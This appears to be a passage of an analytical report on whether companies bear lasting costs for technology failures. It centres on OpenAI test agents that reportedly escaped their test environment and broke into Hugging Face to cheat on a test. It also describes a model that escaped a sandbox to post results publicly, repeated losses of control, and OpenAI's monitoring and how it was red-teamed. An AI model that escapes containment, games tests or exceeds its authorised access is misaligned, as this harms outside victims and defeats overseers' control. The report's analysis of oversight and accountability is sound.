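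There is good evidence of a rush to patch software. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, roughly eight times as many as a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. But the number of patches doesn't prove that a patch caused any particular outage, and the public explanations differ.

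| System | Explanation | Who gave it | Linked to fixes for AI-found flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A defect from a July upgrade, exposed when traffic shifted and server capacity was low | Microsoft | No; Microsoft says AI was not involved |
| FAA network | A flood of connection attempts destabilised old equipment; a contractor had installed a new router at one of two sites under scrutiny | Preliminary findings | No; the FAA says AI played no role |
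| Banks | Badly implemented patches | A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner | Yes |
| NSA internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance | NSA | Not in its public statement |
| NSA internal network | Badly implemented patches | Warner's spokesperson | Yes |

Claims Journal's *When AI Leaves the Screen, the Stakes Change* (2026) reports that the FAA grounded departures three days after expanding an AI system for planning flights. The timing made AI an obvious possible cause, but officials ruled that system out. The root cause was still under investigation.

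The two explanations of the NSA outage may both be true, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. Warner was more cautious than his spokesperson. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) reports that in his written statement he called the assessment preliminary, identified no individual system and did not establish a common cause. Trump administration officials said the outages were not connected, according to Stanciuc. Tangermann's headline, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026), therefore goes further than the evidence.

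In the bank outages, nobody has publicly identified the patch, the flaw it was meant to fix, the model that found the flaw or the person who approved the installation, so it is unclear whether the outages were AI incidents. If a model correctly reported a flaw and engineers then installed a faulty fix too quickly, the model worked and the engineers made an ordinary mistake. If the model recommended the change and staff relied on it without checking what else it would affect, the outage would count as an AI incident. Forlini also asks whether AI tools overstated the danger or recommended too many changes at once.

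It is also unclear whether the banks were careless. Testing each patch for longer would make an outage less likely but would give attackers more time to exploit the flaw it fixes. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. A staged rollout can catch a fault that appears within minutes, as CrowdStrike's did. It would help less with a patch that fails only when traffic is heavy, as Microsoft's July defect did, because the fault could stay hidden for months.

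### The Canadian claim against Microsoft

The law firm Diamond & Diamond filed a proposed class action against Microsoft in Ontario on 16 November, three days after the outage ended. The claimant, a small legal business near Toronto, says it lost clients, billing and working time, and accuses Microsoft of negligence, gross negligence, breach of contract and unfair business practices (Percival, 2026, *Microsoft Hit With Lawsuit in Canada Over Global Outage*).

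The claim relies partly on a promise that the service would be available 99.9 percent of the time each month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Microsoft puts the main disruption at 23 hours and 50 minutes, while insurers used 38 hours in their estimates. By Microsoft's figure, a complete outage would have reduced availability for the month to about 96.7 percent. Some services kept working, so availability as calculated under the contract may be higher.

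Customers who prove a broken promise may receive only credit towards their subscriptions. Diamond & Diamond argues that Canadian consumer protection law overrides some of the contract's limits, but when Percival wrote on 18 November, no court had ruled on this argument or found Microsoft liable. Microsoft had not filed a response, and no judge had certified the case as a class action, so it could not yet proceed on behalf of other customers.

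The lawyers estimate that the outage did more than C$100 million (about US$70 million) of damage in Canada, based on assumptions about how many businesses use the service and how much revenue each might have lost. Even if Microsoft had to pay all of it, that would be less than a thousandth of its annual revenue. Because Microsoft attributes the outage to an ordinary software defect, a victory for the customers would be better evidence of how software failures in general are penalized than of how AI failures are.

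### What "seldom" can mean

The claim that AI failures seldom bring lasting penalties is about the share of failures that lead to such penalties. The total number of failures is harder to find than the number of penalties.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit organisation, consists of cases that people submit. Its *About* page encourages them to submit an event whenever they are unsure whether it qualifies. One editor has contributed 902 new incidents, nearly six times as many as all anonymous contributors combined. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a few people notice and what journalists choose to cover.

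The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS, *Incident 1469*, lists Anysphere, Cursor and Anthropic as alleged developers, PocketOS and Crane as deployers, and the rental firms among those harmed. According to the description, Railway helped recover the data and improve safeguards, but the entry does not list it in any of these roles. The entry also does not record what anyone paid. It links to three reports, while the entry on a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017 links to 29, so the amount of news coverage is a poor guide to harm.

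The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from the news. This avoids relying on volunteers but can preserve errors from early reports. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss, but Railway recovered the data around 27 April, the date of the entry.

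Many failures never appear in either collection. A company that loses data and restores it the same afternoon has little reason to tell anyone, and Crane published his account partly because he was angry with his suppliers. If unreported failures were counted, the share that brought penalties would be lower. Confidential settlements and recent incidents have the opposite effect, because a publicly known failure may have led to an undisclosed payment or may still lead to a penalty.

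The answer also depends on which failures are counted, and the same records could support opposite conclusions. In a hypothetical database of 1,500 incidents, 15 led to a lasting penalty. Most people would call that 1 percent rate rare. But if only 60 of the incidents did more than $10 million of harm, and 12 of the penalties came from those 60, the rate for serious failures is 20 percent.

Most recorded harms are probably too small to bring a large company a lasting penalty under any legal system. *AI agents behaving badly*, a collection of cases published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, includes an agent that deleted a Meta researcher's emails. Anysphere had annualised business revenue of about $2.6 billion in June 2026. If each deleted database cost its owner $100,000 and Anysphere repaid the full amount, 260 such accidents in a year would cost the company 1 percent of that revenue.

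For small harms, then, the share of the loss that the responsible companies paid is a more useful measure. Deloitte returned about a fifth of its fee, while PocketOS appears to have borne most of its own costs. For large harms, researchers could make a fair test by choosing the incidents before anyone knew how they ended. They might take every AI failure in one year that seriously injured someone or cost more than $10 million, and follow the companies for five years. This would still miss unreported failures, but it would stop researchers from picking cases that became famous because of their penalties.

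## What OpenAI has paid for its agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Without being told to, agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and were trying to cheat.

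Fault is easier to trace here than in the PocketOS case. The agents exploited weaknesses in other companies' software, including Hugging Face's, but OpenAI was both developer and deployer: it built the models, ran the test and chose the safeguards. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents had carried it out.

### What Hugging Face lost and what it asked for

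Hugging Face's logs record about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's staff had to detect them, shut them out and work out what they had touched. The cost of that work is unknown, but it fell first on Hugging Face, because a company hacked by a lab's test agents pays for its own clean-up, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out.

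California alleges that OpenAI's agents also uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of code, in May and June. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for five days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. This work counts toward L, the total harm, even if nobody bills OpenAI for it.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on 25 July that he had met OpenAI executives and asked them to release the agents' logs for researchers to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI had agreed to neither request (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). The computing power was for the community that uses Hugging Face's platform, so it would not have repaid the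 company's own costs.

OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that lets security teams use OpenAI's models for defence, and contributed to Hugging Face's review of the attack. In July, when other AI executives were pressing for details, OpenAI promised a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published the report on 26 August, the same day that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. OpenAI's summary quotes short extracts from the agents' messages, whereas Delangue had asked for all the logs.

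The $100 million would have been a small sum for OpenAI, which took in about $109 million a day in the three months to September. If Delangue was valuing the computing at the prices customers pay, supplying it would have cost OpenAI less than that, just as CrowdStrike's free products cost CrowdStrike less than their list price.

Hugging Face could still sue, and it has a stronger position than a stranded airline passenger because the agents broke into its own computers. But laws against hacking usually require intent. "It's that you knowingly hack a website," the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. A negligence claim would avoid that problem, but the economic loss rule might bar it if Hugging Face lost only money. Hugging Face may also prefer to keep working with OpenAI. Delangue thanked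 OpenAI in its announcement of the attack, four days before he published his requests.

The next victim may find negligence easier to prove. Attacks by AI agents are likely to become legally foreseeable risks, according to Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere*.

### What OpenAI spent on its own response

OpenAI removed the model mainly responsible for the attack from research use, delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and strengthened its safeguards. It also brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike.

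The delay may have cost the most. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, so OpenAI spent roughly $20.9 billion, or $227 million a day. If the delay wasted 1 percent of that spending for 30 days, it cost about $68 million. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI could have used the idle computers for something else. OpenAI was also strengthening its safeguards partly because of the abilities of its next model, Astra, so the attack accounts for only part of the expense.

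### Investors and the delayed listing

OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock market, so an event study can't measure how investors reacted. In August investors valued the company at $852 billion (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). That figure probably dates from March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion, in which case it can't reflect the July attack. By 11 November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 47 percent higher, and had completed the first $11 billion of the round (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

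The attack may have cost investors money even though OpenAI's valuation rose. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent was worth about $135 billion in October 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*), which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. If the $852 billion valuation does date from March, OpenAI's value rose 70 percent in the five months before then and 47 percent in the longer period afterwards. The attack may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may competition from Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI in quarterly sales during 2026. Nobody could detect a 2 percent reduction in OpenAI's value, about $25 billion, from valuations set months apart.

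In June, before the attack, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth stayed fast. By November it had put off any listing until 2027.

OpenAI's delay in listing its shares has several commercial explanations. Dina reports that the company had already signalled it might wait for a higher price. Its losses were widening, Anthropic was gaining on it, and some investors were nervous about departing executives. The attack may also have contributed, because a company that lists its shares must tell investors about its legal risks, and OpenAI's were growing. The timing is consistent with that, but the commercial reasons would be enough to explain the delay.

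The delay in listing is a mild penalty even if the attack caused it. Friar said the money OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility about when to list. At the third quarter's rate of loss, that $122 billion would last about 11 quarters.

### Why customers had little reason to leave

OpenAI's revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, which began days before the attack. Sales to businesses doubled, and OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. One would expect businesses to worry more than other customers about agents that attack companies.

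OpenAI had also cut its prices, and it told investors that demand for its newer models and business products had picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Without the attack, sales might have grown faster. In October, however, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Landymore describes this as a controversy over how the company projected its earnings, so it is poor evidence that customers left.

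CrowdStrike's outage hit its own customers, some of whom spent days repairing their machines. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or the products they use. The harm fell on Hugging Face and RubyGems, and neither could punish OpenAI by cancelling a large subscription. Some buyers may have seen the attack as a demonstration of what the models could do. Hutchins thought OpenAI had treated any publicity as good publicity.

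### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026). On 16 November, in San Francisco, he sued the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business whose board the foundation appoints.

Bonta makes two claims in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first is public nuisance, which the airline passengers also claimed against CrowdStrike. He alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet. The second is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public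 that it kept them under strict control and constant oversight.

His case for liability resembles the yardstick's, because he wants to raise the share of the harm that OpenAI bears (s). The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

California law bars OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but the company can argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks. OpenAI's own account partly supports him. One of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what that meant. Knight Capital similarly failed to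 act on 97 warning emails.

The two sides also differ over who discovered the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had found the unusual activity. In August it said the first alert in that investigation came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only because Hugging Face told it about the attack. If he is right, OpenAI will find it harder to defend its assurances of constant oversight.

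According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It has publicly reported 27 of these incidents, Rijo notes, and only some of the 80 involved attacks on outsiders. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If the suit forces OpenAI to disclose the remaining incidents, other victims may learn that they have a claim.

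### How large the civil penalties could be

California is seeking $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law that it proves. If each of the 17,600 alleged actions against Hugging Face counted as a violation, OpenAI would owe $44 million. That is about 0.005 percent of its $852 billion valuation, or roughly the revenue it took in every ten hours in the third quarter.

A court may count the violations differently. The law penalises business practices, and OpenAI could argue that the practice was its single decision to run the test, however many commands the agents then issued. A judge could instead count each agent, or each loss of control, as a violation. California is also seeking penalties from each defendant, which could double the total.

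| What counts as a violation | Number | Penalty at $2,500 each | Share of $50 billion annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | 0.0004% |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | 0.0035% |
| Each action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $44 million | 0.09% |
| Each action, for both defendants | 35,200 | $88 million | 0.18% |
| Each person misled (illustrative) | 1 million | $2.5 billion | 5% |

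The claim about misleading the public could therefore cost OpenAI more than the claim about the attack. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so a million people could plausibly have read a misleading safety statement. But California would have to show that the statement was misleading and persuade the court to count each reader as a violation. A judge can also set the penalty below $2,500 per violation, and probably would if the total seemed out of proportion.

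A $44 million penalty might exceed everything Hugging Face lost, which would put OpenAI's s above 100 percent. Even so, it would give OpenAI little reason to be careful. The penalty would justify spending at most $2.2 million on a precaution that lowered the chance of such an attack by 5 percentage points.

The actual loss may also understate the danger. The agents were trying to get test answers, and Hugging Face stopped them within days. Suppose the same careless testing also carried a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster, such as an attack that shut down hospitals. That chance alone would add $100 million in expected harm. If OpenAI pays only for what happened in July, it pays nothing for that risk.

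### Why an injunction could cost more

Bonta also wants an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change how it tests and monitors its models. OpenAI's revenue grew by about $3.3 billion from the second quarter to the third. If an injunction delayed that growth by a month, OpenAI would lose roughly $1.1 billion of sales in a quarter, 25 times the $44 million penalty.

The effect on OpenAI depends on what the judge orders. An order to keep test agents off the internet might not delay any products, and OpenAI says it has already tightened its controls. An order requiring outside approval before each large test could slow the company for years. California would normally have to win at trial before getting such an order, although it could ask for a temporary one sooner.

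Bonta is also asking OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers unlawful, according to Boone. This demand has no fixed limit per violation, so it could in principle far exceed the civil penalties. But OpenAI is losing money, and it never sold the research model that did most of the damage. California might argue that OpenAI saved money by skipping safeguards, or that careless testing helped it release profitable products sooner. Either argument would require estimating what OpenAI would have earned if it had tested more carefully.

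### OpenAI's reply and the other investigations

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. There is evidence that rivals have the same problem. In November, four non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the same California law. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), one of Anthropic's models submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

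These incidents don't excuse OpenAI if it broke the law. They were also milder than the Hugging Face attack, which lasted two and a half days. On 28 July OpenAI said its review had found nothing else as severe or as large.

Pusateri's point is stronger on the remedy. If a court restricts only OpenAI's testing, customers can move to a rival that tests just as carelessly, and the public gains little. The non-profits are asking for an injunction against all five companies, which would avoid this problem. It would also reduce the penalty for each company, because none would lose business to the others.

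Fifteen states had already demanded more transparency from OpenAI in August, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that they argued the company had failed to test its technology responsibly. Several states are separately suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users.

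The FTC has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic as part of its consumer protection investigation. Answering a subpoena takes legal fees and staff time, but a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. Since the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, the most likely bad outcome for OpenAI is an order governing its future conduct, which it could be fined for breaking.

### CrowdStrike after the same number of months

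By early December 2026, four and a half months had passed since OpenAI admitted responsibility. CrowdStrike reached the same point in early December 2024.

| | CrowdStrike, early December 2024 | OpenAI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffered directly | Its own customers | Hugging Face and other outsiders |
| Investors | Shares had fallen by more than 35 percent, then begun to recover | New funding at a valuation 47 percent above August's |
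| Help offered | Packages worth about $60 million for customers | Access to a security programme for Hugging Face |
| Main lawsuits | Shareholders; Delta, for $500 million | California; four non-profits |
| Officials | A hearing in Congress | FTC subpoenas; California's investigation and suit |

Investors and customers put more pressure on CrowdStrike, while officials moved faster against OpenAI. One reason may be that CrowdStrike's failure harmed customers who had contracts with it, so Delta could sue over its losses and others could ask for discounts. OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders, so more of the pressure has had to come from governments. Officials may also have wanted to make an example of OpenAI because they saw a hacking AI as a new danger, whereas CrowdStrike had made a familiar kind of mistake.

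CrowdStrike's experience suggests that it is too early to total OpenAI's costs from the attack. By the end of January 2025, six months after the outage, CrowdStrike had borne only about half of the $241 million that the outage had cost it by July 2026. Lawsuits were a worse guide to the eventual total than these early costs were. The shareholders' suit looked threatening in December 2024, but it ended without CrowdStrike paying the shareholders anything.

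It is too early to know whether business customers will renew their contracts with OpenAI, what price its shares will fetch when it goes public, or whether Hugging Face will seek damages. Delta waited nearly seven months for the first important ruling in its case against CrowdStrike. At that pace, a California judge would make the first such ruling on Bonta's claims in June 2027, about eleven months after the attack.

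## Checking whether companies changed their practice

A penalty prevents failures only if it changes what a company does, and companies sometimes change without one. To judge whether a change is real, it helps to know what the company did before the failure, what it promised afterwards, how much of that an outsider can verify, and whether rivals made the same change. Precautions cost money, so a company may come under pressure to drop one that its rivals haven't taken.

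### CrowdStrike's updates and the Windows kernel

CrowdStrike said in its August 2024 root cause analysis that it now released channel files in stages instead of to everyone at once, let customers control when the files reached their machines, and had hired outside firms to review the sensor's code.

Customers can check the first two promises by watching when files arrive on their own computers, but they can't easily check whether CrowdStrike tests the files better. Unless the results are public, outsiders learn little from a review by firms that CrowdStrike pays. The standard terms also forbid customers from running their own stress tests.

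CrowdStrike's more than two years without a second worldwide crash are weaker evidence than they seem that the company changed its practice. Suppose its old methods would have caused such a crash every five years on average. Without changing them, the company would still have had about a 62 percent chance of avoiding another between July 2024 and December 2026.

As for rivals, CrowdStrike was the one catching up, since Symantec had begun staging its updates after its own failure in 2007.

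Schneier and Raghavan, writing on Schneier on Security, suggest sending an update to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone. They also want companies to break their own systems on purpose, as Netflix does with Chaos Monkey, a tool that causes failures so that engineers have to build services that survive them. They argue that regulators should require this kind of process instead of a fixed list of tests, because nobody can predict every way complex software might fail.

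Microsoft could limit the damage from any supplier's faulty update, because it controls how security tools work with Windows. If a tool could do its job outside the kernel, a fault like the one in Channel File 291 would crash the tool and leave the computer running. This is harder than staging a file, because the tools would still need the early start and the protection from intruders that the kernel gives them, and each security company would have to rewrite part of its product. But an engineer could easily verify the result by loading a malformed file on a test machine and seeing what crashed. Investors gave Microsoft little reason to hurry. Its shares moved only about 1 percent on the day of the outage, according to Computer Weekly's *One year on from the CrowdStrike outage*.

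### Whether customers came to depend less on one supplier

A Computer Weekly opinion article in July 2025 doubted that businesses had learned much. It argued that a fault at one supplier could still spread widely, and that companies should not rely on one cloud service as the backup for another. The article was not based on a survey, but CrowdStrike's own figures suggest the same, with just over half of its subscribers using six or more of its modules by July 2026.

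The compensation for the outage contributed to this, because Falcon Flex gives customers incentives to consolidate on CrowdStrike's products, as CRN explains. Customers who accepted the free software therefore became more dependent on CrowdStrike. The purchase of Zscaler would increase this dependence, because a business that buys from both companies would then have one supplier instead of two.

Staying with one supplier can be reasonable. Suppose a business has 10,000 computers, and any security supplier has a 2 percent chance each year of crashing every machine it protects. With one supplier, the business has a 2 percent chance of losing all 10,000. If two suppliers each protect half, it has about a 4 percent chance of losing 5,000 and a 0.04 percent chance of losing them all in the same year. The average loss is 200 machines a year either way. A second supplier would help an airline that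 could keep flying with half its computers. If losing half would stop its flights anyway, a second supplier would make the airline stop about twice as often.

Practising recovery and keeping spare systems may do more good than adding suppliers. Schneier and Raghavan point out that both measures also reduce a customer's short-term profit, so customers are tempted to skip precautions, as CrowdStrike was.

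### OpenAI's pauses, reports and monitoring

Before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI monitored how its employees used its most advanced models. It also monitored many of its largest runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. But it did not monitor the tests the agents escaped from.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI also promised to monitor all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

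In September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will disclose more. One research model had written instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal constraints. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that it is internal and voluntary. OpenAI still decides what to publish, and it has told California about far more losses of control than it has reported publicly.

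OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after saying it was reviewing cases in which its agents exceeded their instructions on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. These incidents happened over the summer, so they don't necessarily mean the August safeguards failed.

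OpenAI had resumed training by 23 October, with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and that the models found weaknesses, including new routes to the internet. Six days later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a wider monitoring system, in which automated checks pass suspicious activity to people who can intervene. OpenAI kept publishing after California sued it on 16 November, releasing *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November and *How we measure alignment* (2026) on 3 December.

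Outsiders can verify only some of this. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they found new weaknesses in the monitoring as of 21 July, after three weeks of deep access, but they did not evaluate the changes then in progress. The best independent evidence therefore covers OpenAI's monitoring before those changes.

OpenAI ran its current monitoring on records of the July attack and concluded that the system would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used those same events to improve the monitoring. A fairer test would use an incident that the system's designers had never seen.

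Rivals followed only in part. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Yet Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. The leading AI companies signed a public letter about "pacing" the technology, but in August neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development altogether.

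### What prompted the changes

Dates help narrow down why a company changed its practice. A lawsuit filed in November can't have caused a pause that began in July, although fear of a lawsuit might have.

| Change | Pressure at the time | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike stages its channel files, August 2024 | Falling shares, angry customers, first shareholder suit | Fear of a second crash and of losing customers |
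| OpenAI's first training pause, July 2026 (announced in August) | The Hugging Face attack, public alarm | Concern about its own models |
| OpenAI's technical report on the attack, August 2026 | Demands for details from Hugging Face and other AI companies | Public criticism |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | Incidents on government websites, lawmakers' demands | Concern about its own models and about officials' reaction |

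Most of the pushback from CrowdStrike's customers came after the company had changed its practice. According to Computer Weekly's figures, its annual subscriptions grew more than 25% less in the quarter after the outage than in the quarter before. CrowdStrike couldn't have known about this slowdown when it began releasing its updates in stages, so it was responding at most to the threat of lost sales.

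The legal penalty OpenAI could face is too small to explain what the company spent. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models. At that rate, the $44 million OpenAI would save by avoiding a penalty in California's suit would cover monitoring for about $220 million worth of computing, which is roughly the company's total spending in a day. Investigating the attack probably used another $4 million to $15 million of computing, according to experts cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

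OpenAI's own rules were a more direct cause of its later precautions. In early August, it concluded that its unreleased model Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had better safeguards. Forlini reports that OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the attack had made them more urgent. Ignoring the framework might also have broken California's SB 53, which carries a fine of at most $1 million per violation.

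But a company can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models became too capable in certain ways, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI is also revising its framework, and in July it dissolved the team responsible for the framework. OpenAI called this streamlining before a possible stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Investors can therefore push against caution as well as for it. Some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about the dangers of AI.

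OpenAI also had practical reasons to act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face first overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services until it failed, and later took control of part of its research network. A model that cheats on tests or ignores its instructions is a worse product. In an interview quoted by the AI blogger Zvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the reason for slowing down was that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Misalignment here means pursuing something other than what the developer intended.

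OpenAI had paused use of a model before the attack, when no outsider was threatening a penalty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited-access model built to work alone for long periods. Staff told it to post some results only to the company's internal chat. Instead, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website for code. OpenAI withdrew access, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored access several weeks before 20 July.

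This is good evidence that a company will sometimes take precautions out of self-interest, but also that it may not apply the lesson widely. OpenAI added monitoring for that model's internal use, but not for the cybersecurity tests in which other agents were also getting around their restrictions.

The effect of staff pressure is harder to isolate because the people calling for caution included OpenAI's leaders. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in August for ways to coordinate a slower pace between companies and countries. It is difficult to tell from outside whether he was changing company policy or explaining it.

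### The hope for a warning shot

In debates about AI risk, a *warning shot* is a visible but limited failure that persuades people to take serious precautions before a worse one. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot "for us and for the world".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that an AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone, doubt that such warnings will be enough. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives several reasons.

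People get used to bad signs. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people were unconcerned. People may also learn the wrong lesson from an early disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable enough to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any early disaster would come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, AI companies could answer that the world needed better AI to defend against it.

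They also doubt that large shocks lead to sensible precautions. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and experts could not rule out that it had escaped from a laboratory. Yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025, and they thought the subject might have become harder to address because it was now political.

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the writer Gwern objects that people infer that an early failure was a warning shot rather than observing it. If nothing terrible happened, people can disagree about whether the failure was a narrow escape or a minor bug that somebody has already fixed. Someone who promises to worry once there is a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to treating any particular event as one.

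Gwern gives the example of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users. It obviously couldn't carry out its threats, so people found it funny and made jokes and songs about it. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and the public got used to it. Gwern compares this to the "normalization of deviance" that comes before many industrial accidents, in which people ignore small faults because nothing bad has come of them yet.

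The events before the Hugging Face attack fit Gwern's account well. After the missed warning in May, OpenAI's staff repaired the service the agents had overloaded and restarted the tests, without realising that agents had been using it to communicate. Zvi warns in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that a developer who keeps patching one problem at a time is "sitting on a time bomb".

The response to the attack itself fits less well, because the attack did not look clumsy and few people treated it as a joke. It changed OpenAI's conduct more than the law. OpenAI paused training, AI companies signed the letter, and members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). But President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon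 reports.

### Aviation and the case for optimism

Aviation is the best example of an industry that learns from its failures, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite it. Every airliner crash leads to an exhaustive investigation, and they put the American rate of fatal accidents at less than one per 20 million flight hours. They also cite the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA concluded that damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe probably started the fire, and that the pure oxygen in the cabin made it worse. Fifteen of the next 16 missions succeeded.

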